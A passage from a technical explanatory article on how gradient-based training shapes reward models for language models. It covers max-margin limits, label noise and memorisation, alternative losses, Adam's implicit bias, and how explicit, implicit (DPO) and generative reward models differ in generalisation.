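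The simplicity bias of neural networks does not determine which feature the network relies on in these examples, because content and length are both single linear features. The same is true of the two competing features in the simulation by Puli and colleagues. They also argue that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why a network fails to pick up the more reliable feature later. On the margin account, the network does not switch to the reliable feature because doing so would require a larger norm once the head can memorise the exceptions.

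The initial head $w_0$ also matters less as training continues. If the max-margin solution gives two responses different rewards, the share of the reward gap due to $w_0$ tends to zero. In the limit, $w_0$ can affect the ranking only when that solution gives both responses the same reward. The pretrained backbone still matters because the difference vectors depend on it.

Held-out loss can be misleading during the slow approach to the limit. As the head grows, the gaps for new pairs that it misranks become more negative, and the loss on those pairs rises in proportion. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image network, its validation error fell from 12.4% after 50 passes to 8.9% after 4,000, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. A developer who stopped training a reward model when its held-out loss began to rise might stop while its rankings were still improving. Its predicted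 probabilities would still be getting worse, however, because it would be growing more confident in its wrong rankings.

### What a direct test would measure

*Position* describes the signs of margin maximisation that should appear in a real network. Once the network fits all its training data, the smallest gap divided by the norm should keep rising, and the last layer should turn towards the max-margin solution for the representations it receives. The paper cites work from 2020 that found such trends in small networks trained on standard image datasets.

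Researchers could make the same measurements on a reward model. They would save its last-layer representations for the training pairs at several points in training, solve the max-margin problem for the difference vectors, and compute the cosine between the solution and the actual head. They would also need to compute the head's cosine with the average difference vector, because the two directions coincide in data like the second version of the ten pairs. A head that began close to the average and later turned towards the max-margin solution would be good evidence for the account. The paraphrase check by Razin and colleagues shows only that the max-margin solution ranks new responses as well as the trained model does.

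Changing the training pairs would test the account without access to the network's internals. Duplicating pairs in which the longer response won should make little difference to a reward model close to the limit. Adding a few new pairs in which the shorter response won could change the model a lot, provided it cannot easily memorise them.

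## When the margin explanation holds and when it fails

The max-margin theorem assumes that some head ranks every training pair correctly, training never stops, the loss has an exponential tail, the optimiser is plain gradient descent and the backbone stays fixed. Reward-model training usually breaks several of these assumptions. Breaking some of them barely changes the results for the ten pairs, but breaking others changes which response the head scores higher.

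### When annotators disagree

No reward model can rank every pair correctly if the same comparison appears with opposite labels. If nine out of ten annotators prefer the first of two responses, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\ln 9 = 2.20$, where it is 0.33. Widening the gap to 10 would raise the loss to 1.00.

Suppose ten annotators judge each of the original ten pairs, and one of them always disagrees with the other nine. The best gap for both kinds of pair is then 2.20, so content gets a weight of 2.20 and length gets none. These weights are finite and point in the max-margin direction, but they point that way only because annotators disagree equally often about both kinds. If three of the ten annotators disagree with the majority on the tenth pair, its best gap is only 0.85, and content gets a weight of 1.52 and length 0.22. The weights again depend on how often annotators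 choose each response, as in the statistical account.

Real datasets probably mix features that annotators disagree about with features that they never vote against. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, analyse gradient descent in such cases by dividing the data into a part whose labels conflict and a part that is separable. The weights settle at finite values along the directions that the conflicting part spans, and these values minimise that part's loss. The component of the weights orthogonal to those directions keeps growing, and its direction approaches the max-margin solution for the separable pairs' differences in that orthogonal space.

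In the second version of the ten pairs, every difference vector is $(1,3)$, and the limiting head gives length three times the weight of content. If we add ten pairs that differ only in length, by 3, and annotators choose the longer response in nine of them, the new pairs hold the weight on length at $\tfrac13\ln 9 = 0.73$. The weight on content still grows without limit, so length's share of the head shrinks to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, however, it takes about 2,000 steps before a difference of 1 in content outweighs a difference of 3 in length.

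### Fitting labels that contradict each other

Each pair usually has only one label, so a dataset can look free of contradictions even if another annotator would have reversed many of the labels. A network that can tell the pairs apart can fit all of these labels by memorising the exceptions to its general rules.

A head on a fixed backbone can fit only a limited number of arbitrary labels. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a head with $d$ inputs can typically fit arbitrary labels on up to about $2d$ pairs. The Skywork model's head has 4,096 inputs, so its limit is roughly 8,000 pairs. A head can fit many more labels if most of them follow a pattern. But if one label in ten is arbitrary, a dataset of 80,000 pairs contains 8,000 arbitrary labels, and the head has to fit the other 72,000 as well.

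Training the backbone too removes most of this limit. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues found that language models readily memorise wrong answers in synthetic tasks such as four-digit addition, often with little damage to their reasoning on other problems. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that the training loss of reward models with 1 billion parameters dropped sharply at the start of each new pass through the data. The pattern continued in five runs of ten passes, and they concluded that the models had memorised every pair.

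Two of the theorem's assumptions, a fixed backbone and separable pairs, tend to conflict in practice. The pairs in a large dataset are often not separable when the backbone is fixed. Training the backbone can make them separable, but then the theorem, which covers only the head, no longer describes the training.

Developers can also bring a dataset closer to separability by removing disputed pairs. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five judgements for most comparisons. Agreement among the raw judgements was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, and excluded another 22% whose average was close to a tie. Agreement rose to 0.88, partly because the procedure selects judgements that agree.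 The filter also removes the pairs that would keep some weights finite.

### How long training lasts

The head's distance from its limiting direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. Going from 300 updates to 1,000 therefore removes less than a fifth of the remaining distance, and halving the distance left at 1,000 requires training to a million updates.

Published recipes stop far short of that, even when they make more than the usual single pass through the data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made eight passes in batches of 64, which is only about a thousand updates on a dataset the size of HelpSteer2. Verhoeven and colleagues made three passes to study memorisation, but the best results on held-out pairs came after one. Held-out accuracy fell from 65% after the first pass to 63% at the end on PRISM, a set of conversations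 with raters from many countries, and from 72% to 69% on an English subset of Community Alignment.

These falls contrast with the results for Soudry and colleagues' image network, whose validation error improved for thousands of passes. Longer training brings the head closer to a large margin, but if many labels are arbitrary, the head also memorises them, which can reduce accuracy more than the better margin increases it. Nobody has measured how much of the reward models' decline comes from label noise.

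Other theorems cover training that stops early. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) examines how soon gradient methods reach a substantial margin, which takes much less time than reaching the largest one. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) shows that early progress can depend on the wide margin of the typical examples instead of the much narrower margin of the rare ones. A reward head whose training stops after a thousand steps may therefore separate ordinary pairs well before the exceptions have much influence, as happens with the ten pairs. These guarantees concern new data that resemble the training data, so they can hold even if the head relies on length wherever length predicts the choice.

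### Losses that stop at a finite gap

Unlike the ordinary loss, several common alternatives are lowest at a finite gap. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ only:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g).$$

The minimum is at $g = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.20 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Real disagreement among annotators gives the same formula, but smoothing applies the same disagreement rate to every pair.

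In the version with a private direction for each pair, the head can give all ten pairs a gap of exactly 2.20, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest head that does so. The max-margin solution for that version already gave every pair a gap of 1, so smoothing leads to the same solution multiplied by 2.20. The weights become 0.70 on content and 0.36 on length. A new pair whose better response is shorter gets a gap of −0.39 instead of −0.18, so the model still ranks it incorrectly. A squared loss that pulls every gap towards 1 gives the max-margin solution itself.

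Smoothing speeds up convergence. In the original ten pairs, after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on length is about 0.01 with smoothing and 0.37 without it. With smoothing, the target is finite, so training approaches it exponentially instead of logarithmically.

A penalty on the weights also gives a finite solution, but it points in a different direction. The next table shows the final weight on length per unit of weight on content when we add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the average loss.

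| Loss | Original ten pairs | With private directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, in the limit | 0 | 0.52 |
| Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.52 |
| Squared loss with a target gap of 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Weight penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Weight penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.36 | 0.87 |

A weak penalty gives nearly the max-margin direction, and a strong one keeps the head close to the average difference vector, much as early stopping does. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the head misranks the tenth of the original pairs even after training converges.

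Smoothing no longer agrees with the max-margin solution when some pairs are much easier than others. For two pairs with difference vectors $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, the max-margin head is $(1,0)$, which gives the second pair a gap of 3. Smoothing requires both gaps to be 2.20, and the only head that does this has a weight of 2.20 on content and −4.39 on length. It penalises length heavily just to hold the easy pair's gap down to 2.20. A squared loss on the gaps has the same defect.

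Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, also derive a finite reward gap, but in a different way. Their reward model outputs a probability distribution over how likely people are to prefer the chosen response, and the loss penalises distributions that differ from a uniform one. They prove that the predicted preference that minimises this loss is always below 100%. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, it corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(1 + 1/\lambda)$, which is 0.69 for $\lambda = 1$ and 2.40 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The proof assumes the outputs for each pair can take any value, so it determines the size of the gaps but not which features produce them.

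### Labelled margins

A labelled margin $m$ records the strength of a preference and can enter the loss in two ways. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted $m$ from the reward gap $g$, which gives $-\log\sigma(g - m)$. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by $m$.

Neither method changes the limit for separable data. When the gap is large, $-\log\sigma(g-m)$ is almost exactly $e^m e^{-g}$, so a labelled margin of 3 has the same effect as counting the pair 20 times. Repeating a pair leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. If only the tenth of the original pairs had a labelled margin of 3, the weight on length would settle at −0.13 instead of 0.37. In either case, the growing weight on content would make the weight on length irrelevant. A labelled margin can have a lasting effect only if something else keeps the weights finite.

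The experiments show small and inconsistent differences. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the same 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The ordinary loss and the subtracted margin both reached 91.5%, and the multiplied loss reached 92.7%. A model that used a squared loss to predict helpfulness ratings of single responses reached 93.0%. Starting the Bradley-Terry models from this regression model raised their scores to 92.7% with the ordinary loss, 93.0% with the subtracted margin and 93.7% with the multiplied loss.

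Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two margin losses in six combinations of dataset and base model. Multiplying the loss gave the higher average on RewardBench in five of them, but the lower average on RM-Bench in four. They also tested three losses of their own and soft labels, a version of label smoothing in which the target probability ranges from 65% to 95% depending on the strength of the preference. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, five different losses came first in the six combinations, so no loss reliably reduced the effect of style.

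If training had come close to the limit, the ordinary, subtracted and multiplied losses should have produced nearly the same rankings. The remaining differences are consistent with training that stopped early, but variation between runs could be just as large.

### Ordered ratings and bounded scores

Afsharrad and colleagues introduced losses that treat annotators' ratings as ordered categories, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Thresholds divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each rating, and training fits the thresholds together with the rewards. One of the losses is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's rating. That probability is high when the gap is in the middle of the rating's interval and lower when the gap is near a threshold.

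Their first theorem shows that the loss can also lack a finite minimum in this setting. Suppose some reward function and thresholds place every training gap in the correct interval. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a factor $c > 1$ widens the intervals and moves each gap further from the nearest threshold, so the loss falls. As $c$ grows, the loss approaches zero, so no finite solution minimizes it. More detailed labels therefore do not by themselves stop the weights from growing.

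The remedy is to penalize the squared thresholds, which grew steadily in training without the penalty, as the theorem predicts. The penalty does not apply to the rewards, and a pair with the highest rating has no upper threshold, so nothing directly limits its reward gap. Pairs with middling ratings limit that gap only to the extent that they share features with the highest-rated pairs.

The best of these losses seems to make errors much smaller. On RewardBench, a model trained with the ordinary loss ranked 433 pairs incorrectly, with an average gap of 3.8 and some gaps as large as 20. The ordinal model ranked 282 incorrectly, with an average gap of 0.5. Part of the drop in average gap may only reflect scale, because penalised thresholds keep all the rewards on a smaller scale and would shrink the gaps even if the mistakes were the same. A fair comparison would divide each model's gaps on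 the pairs it ranks incorrectly by its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of the ratings with random ones, the ordinal model's accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Under the margin account, many of the wrong labels would become support vectors and help determine the limiting head. The result suggests that even after eight passes, these models were still averaging over their data more than fitting the hardest pairs. Alternatively, they may have memorised the random ratings without much harm to other rankings, as in Du and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

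A bounded score does not necessarily bound the weights either. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of quality ratings. The loss depends on the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. Training therefore shifts the chosen response's distribution towards the top rating and the rejected response's towards the bottom one. Putting all the probability on a single rating requires infinitely large inputs to the final softmax, so these inputs still grow without limit on data that the network can fit perfectly.

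### Adam's different margin

Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so its steps resemble those of a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Ji and Telgarsky cite earlier proofs that related methods also maximise a margin, but with a different measure of the head's size.

For Adam, the relevant size is the largest single weight. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved this for logistic regression in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024). Adam's limit solves

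$$\min_w \max_k |w_k| \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i.$$

If every difference vector is $(1,3)$, Adam minimizes the largest weight by making both weights equal, which gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. Plain gradient descent gives $(0.1, 0.3)$. The head trained with Adam therefore relies less on length, but it still misranks a new pair whose better response is shorter by 3.

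With private directions, changing the optimiser reverses the ranking. Let $M$ be the largest allowed weight. Content and a private direction can together contribute at most $M + 3M = 4M$ to a gap. Any positive weight $b$ on length adds $3b$ to the nine common pairs but subtracts $3b$ from the tenth, so $M$ would have to rise to compensate. The best solution is therefore $M = 0.25$ and $b = 0$.

| Version of the ten pairs | Gradient descent: content, length | Gap of the new pair | Adam: content, length | Gap of the new pair |
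|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| Length always favours the chosen response | 0.10, 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Each pair has a private direction | 0.32, 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.25, 0 | 0.25 |

Under plain gradient descent, a head that uses length does not have to memorise every common pair quite as strongly. Under Adam, the stronger memorisation adds no disadvantage, because ten weights of 0.25 count no more than a single weight of 0.25. The previous section's account of shortcuts therefore depends on the optimiser.

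Adam's advantage here depends on each feature having its own coordinate. Rotating the representation doesn't change the predictions of plain gradient descent, but it can completely change Adam's solution. Nothing suggests that a language model stores length in a single coordinate, so this result does not show that Adam protects real reward models from shortcuts.

The theorem also covers only training on all the pairs at once, with a learning rate that shrinks over time. It leaves out the small constant $\epsilon$ that Adam adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like plain gradient descent. Over a very long run, Adam with $\epsilon$ could therefore drift from the theorem's limit towards that of gradient descent. Verhoeven and colleagues used AdamW, which also shrinks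 the weights slightly at each step, keeping them from growing forever.

### When the backbone trains too

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) gives the best-known extension of the theorem to whole networks. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. An $L$-layer network has this property if it has no bias terms and uses ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero.

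Lyu and Li assume that gradient descent has already brought the loss low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the margin, divided by the appropriate power of the parameters' norm, keeps rising. Any direction that the parameters approach satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of

$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i,$$

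where $g_i(\theta)$ is the reward gap that the whole network gives to pair $i$. These conditions hold at the best solution, but they can also hold at much worse ones.

In a minimal example where the backbone can rescale each feature, the reward is $u_1 v_1$ times content plus $u_2 v_2$ times length. The backbone trains $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the head trains $u_1$ and $u_2$. This network is homogeneous of degree 2. If all difference vectors are $(1,3)$, the solution with the smallest norm uses length alone, with $u_2 = v_2 = 0.58$ and a squared norm of 0.67. Using content alone requires $u_1 = v_1 = 1$ and a squared norm of 2, but it also satisfies the first-order conditions, so the theorem does not rule it out.

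The best solution puts all the weight on length, while gradient descent on a fixed backbone puts three quarters there and Adam puts half. Once the backbone can amplify a feature, the head needs less weight to use it, and amplification is most efficient for the feature that already differs most. Training the backbone can therefore strengthen a shortcut. It can also build a better feature for content, but not in this example, where the backbone can only rescale features.

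Transformers are not homogeneous. Their normalisation layers divide each vector by its own size, which cancels most of the effect of scaling the weights before them. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, and the two scale differently when all parameters grow by the same factor. With LoRA, which Verhoeven and colleagues used, the original weights stay fixed, so even in a simple network, scaling the trained parameters does not scale the output by a fixed power of that factor. The theorem is therefore a guide to what might happen in a reward model, but does not prove that it will.

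When the backbone is trained, the network can also widen reward gaps by lengthening its representations. Leaving out the constant $b$, the reward is the product of the length of the head's weight vector, the length of the representation, and the cosine of the angle between them, so a longer representation can raise a score even if the head's direction stays the same. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as the Bayesian work above, reports that the lengths of reward models' representations become excessively spread out in training. It identifies this spread as the main source of over-optimisation, in which a reward model fits its training pairs but becomes unreliable on unfamiliar responses.

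The paper's remedy is a penalty that keeps the sum of the rewards in each batch close to zero, which discourages extreme scores. It does not cap the gap within a pair, since rewards of 10 and −10 also sum to zero. If much of the growth comes from the representations, measuring whether the head turns towards the max-margin solution would miss an important part of what training does. The max-margin solution would also keep moving as the difference vectors change.

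### Which pairs reward models memorise

The private-direction example predicts that a reward model memorises mainly the pairs that break its general rules. Verhoeven and colleagues tested what reward models memorise by training the same model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 runs and absent from the other five. They define the memorisation of a pair as

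$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in the training data}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. They kept all of a person's comparisons together, so the model could not learn that person's tastes from other pairs.

Under the same test, the one exception among the ten pairs should show far more memorisation than the nine common pairs. In the limit, every pair in the training data has a gap of 1. Leaving out a common pair lowers its gap only to 0.79, because training on the other eight also raises it. Leaving out the exception lowers its gap to −0.73.

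The main result seems to contradict this. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict memorisation from 84 labelled features of the responses in each pair, along with the datasets' own information about users and models. Pairs with large labelled margins showed more memorisation than pairs on which the annotator had only a slight preference. The researchers call this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would memorise difficult comparisons and handle obvious ones with general rules.

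But a large labelled margin shows that the pair was easy for the annotator, and the pair may still be hard for the model. On PRISM, the labelled margin affected performance on training pairs about three times as strongly as on held-out pairs, where the models were not much better at predicting strong preferences than weak ones, except at the extremes. A strong preference that follows no rule the model has learned is an exception in the same sense as in the ten pairs, even if the choice was obvious to the annotator.

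The loss used for PRISM probably also produced part of the result. It included the labelled margin, so training required larger gaps for strongly preferred responses. Larger gaps mean higher probabilities on the training pairs, and the memorisation measure counts them. (The paper prints the margin with a plus sign, but the Llama 2 method that it follows subtracts it.)

The margin explanation does not cover Community Alignment, where the association was at least as strong even though the loss contained no labelled margin. That dataset records only which of four responses a person liked best. The researchers estimated strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered, but only about 2% of conversations start from a shared prompt. The estimate measures how much people agree rather than how strongly one person prefers a response.

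Other findings fit the private-direction account well. Memorisation was high when the chosen response was shorter or simpler than the rejected one, and low when it was longer or more complex. An automatic feature search found that the most strongly memorised pairs in PRISM often had very short chosen responses, some only one word long. Length and complexity also affected performance on held-out pairs more than twice as much as on training pairs. The ten pairs are an extreme case of this, because memorisation gives every training pair the same gap, while the gap on a new pair depends on whether length agrees with content.

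The reward models learned other such rules besides length. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of the language models that people usually preferred. When someone chose a response from a generally less popular model, the reward models had to memorise that choice. They also predicted preferences for compliant answers well on new pairs but seemed to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

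Five held-out runs give a noisy estimate for any single pair, and the labelled features explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. A smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. All the associations come from existing pairs, so a short chosen response may also differ from an ordinary one in topic or tone. Retraining on PRISM without the labelled margin in the loss would show how much of the memorisation of strongly preferred responses comes from the loss itself.

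## How the way the score is computed changes what is learned

Most of the explanations so far concern explicit reward models, which compute the score with a reward head. An implicit reward model can use the same preference pairs, loss and pretrained network, but it computes the reward from the probabilities that the network gives to the words of a response. According to Razin and colleagues, this makes the reward depend more on the exact words of a response and less on its meaning. Generative reward models use the same kind of network to generate a verdict in words.

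### A reward made of probabilities

The implicit reward comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to skip the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the ideal result of RLHF, in which the reward rescales the probabilities of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the original language model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

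where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (Here a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty for drifting, the opposite of the convention in Shapira and colleagues' calculation.) Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ on the pairs directly. The implicit reward is therefore

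$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward is zero for every response before training and becomes positive for responses that training makes more probable. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Razin and colleagues used, a reward of 1 for a 200-token response means that each token has become about 1.65 times as probable on average.

Developers use DPO mainly to train a model to write good responses, but the same model can also rank responses from other sources. Several earlier studies found that it usually ranks them less accurately than an explicit reward model does. Razin and colleagues set out to explain why, given that the two differ only in how they compute the reward.

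### How one update affects other responses

Their analysis fixes the backbone and trains only the last layer. For an explicit model, that layer is the reward head, and the gradient step derived earlier for a pair with reward gap $g$ changes the reward of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\,\sigma(-g)\; h(x',y')\cdot\big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The wording of $y'$ matters only through its representation. If the network represents "certainly" and "yes" similarly, an update that raises the reward of one will usually raise the reward of the other.

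In an implicit model, the last layer has a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. The reward adds up contributions from all the tokens of a response, so the effect of an update is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. To first order in the learning rate,

$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx \eta\,\beta^2\sigma(-g)\,\big[S(y_c) - S(y_r)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}\; h'_k\cdot h_l.$$

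Here $h'_k$ represents the prompt $x'$ and the part of $y'$ before its $k$-th token, and $h_l$ represents the same for the training response $v$. The coefficient is

$$\rho_{kl} = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - p_{kl} - q_{kl} + a_{kl}.$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The model assigns probability $p_{kl}$ to the new response's token at the training response's position, and $q_{kl}$ to the training response's token at the new response's position. The last term, $a_{kl}$, is the probability that sampling one token at each position gives the same token both times.

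The coefficient is positive for matching tokens, so similar representations have the same effect as in an explicit model. It can be negative for different tokens, especially if each is a likely alternative to the other, as synonyms are. An update can then lower a response's reward because the response is similar in meaning to the chosen one but uses different words.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and that the model answers "yes" with probability 50%, "certainly" with 30%, "no" with 15% and "nope" with 5%. We now make one update on a pair with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected. Leaving out the common factor, the rewards change as follows:

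| Answer | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|
| yes | +0.65 |
| certainly | −0.35 |
| no | −1.35 |
| nope | −0.35 |

The reward of "certainly" falls even though it means the same as the chosen answer, "yes". It falls by exactly as much as the reward of "nope", so the model has learned nothing about which is better. An explicit model would widen the gap between them if its representation changes from "nope" to "certainly" in roughly the same direction as from "no" to "yes".

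### Answers in words that training never used

Razin and colleagues' theorem on explicit models also covers implicit ones. It assumes a fixed backbone, one-token responses, and training pairs that both kinds of model can rank correctly. Under these assumptions, the implicit model's accuracy on responses that never appear in training is exactly 0.5, however long it trains and however good its representations are.

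In the proof, the term that makes the probabilities sum to one is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the reward gap. The loss then depends only on the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, and training changes only those vectors. Two unseen tokens therefore keep equal rewards, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half a correct answer.

These conditions are narrow. Real responses are long and share many words with the training data, and training the backbone also changes the rewards of words that never occurred in that data. The result also depends on the responses being new. Im and Li proved, under similar assumptions, that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

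The experiment with statements to agree or disagree with has neither the fixed backbone nor the one-token limit. Razin and colleagues trained both explicit and implicit models on its 80 training prompts, starting from the same four small language models. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly with the original wording, including pairs for 40 new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models' accuracy was only 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones.

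An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than the theorem's 0.5, and means that the implicit models almost always scored the disagreeing paraphrase higher. The wording of the responses may explain why. Two of the four rejected answers in training began with "My judgement", and none of the chosen answers began with "My". Training therefore lowers the probability of "My" as an opening word, which lowers the implicit reward of both paraphrases of agreement, because they began with "My response would be". The paraphrases of disagreement began with "I lean toward". If this is the reason, the experiment is good evidence that implicit models depend on particular tokens, but the near-zero accuracy is specific to these sentences. Paraphrases of agreement that began with "In my opinion" might have scored well, because half of the chosen answers began with "In my view".

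### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

The larger experiments used ordinary preference data and six instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat responses, or 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH, and updated all the parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses with as few shared words as possible and to translate them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

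The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six language models with three training runs each. The "yes/no" columns are for a generative reward model described below.

| Test pairs | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Chat training: yes/no | Maths training: explicit | Maths training: implicit | Maths training: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
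| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |

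After chat training, the explicit models were more accurate on all four versions of the chat test. On the original and paraphrased responses, they were more accurate in all 18 comparisons between models with the same starting point. Razin and colleagues explain both leads the same way, because new responses in the original test set often express familiar content in different words.

The translation results fit this explanation less well. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by about 6.5 points, which is a larger share of the implicit models' smaller lead over chance. But translation into French, which should leave even fewer words in common with the training data, lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0. For Spanish, the drops were 9.0 and 3.4 points. Implicit models were still less accurate than explicit ones on translated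 text, but they may rely partly on properties that survive translation, such as length, layout, names and numbers. The experiments can't settle this because they measured accuracy and the size of reward gaps, not the weight of any particular feature.

They also don't show that implicit models prefer elaborate style more strongly. SOLAR, the implicit reward model in the RM-Bench results, did better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, unlike the explicit models in that comparison. A model can be sensitive to particular tokens without preferring long or formatted answers, and vice versa.

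Implicit models matched or beat explicit ones in several tests on subjects outside their training data. After training on chat, implicit models were 22 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench's maths pairs, 8 points more accurate on code, and about equal on RewardMATH. After training on maths, they were 14 points more accurate on code but slightly less accurate on chat, where both kinds of model scored below 50%.

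Explicit and implicit models differed most on RewardBench's maths pairs. After maths training, explicit models scored 98.8% on these pairs and implicit models 51.5%. After chat training, explicit models scored 51.3% and implicit models 73.7%. Razin and colleagues count the move from RewardMATH to these pairs as a change of wording within one subject, so they cite the explicit models' 98.8% as support for their account. That score is even higher than the explicit models' score on new pairs from their own training collection, so a single cue may separate most of the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, though it is unclear whether that cue has anything to do with correct mathematics.

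Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models do better on code. Their sensitivity to tokens may help when a single token decides whether a program works. Two programs that differ by one letter can have nearly the same representation, which makes them hard for an explicit head to distinguish. An implicit reward includes the log-probability of the changed token. After chat training, the average reward gap between two programs was indeed small in both kinds of model, at 0.41 and 0.32 standard deviations of the rewards, compared with 1.01 and 0.81 for the original chat pairs.

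Two other differences between the models could have produced these results. An implicit reward uses the representations of every position in the response, while an explicit head usually uses only the last one. The implicit reward also subtracts a reference model's log-probability, which the explicit reward does not. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average of the representations at all positions and an implicit one without the reference model, both from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither change removed the pattern, and changing the learning rate and $\beta$ made little difference.

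Implicit models can learn to rank responses accurately without learning to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained implicit models to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, without producing a single correct route. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that implicit models rank less accurately because they also have to learn to write good responses, which is often harder than recognising them.

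### Reward models that answer in words

The simplest generative reward model takes a prompt and a response, adds a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. If nearly all the probability goes to "Yes" and "No", this ranks responses in the same order as the log-odds

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\cdot h,$$

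where $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the last layer's vectors for the two words and $h$ represents everything up to the question. The difference between the vectors works like a reward head, except that it already has a meaning before reward training starts. The words of the response affect the score only through $h$, as in an explicit model, so the problem with unseen tokens does not arise.

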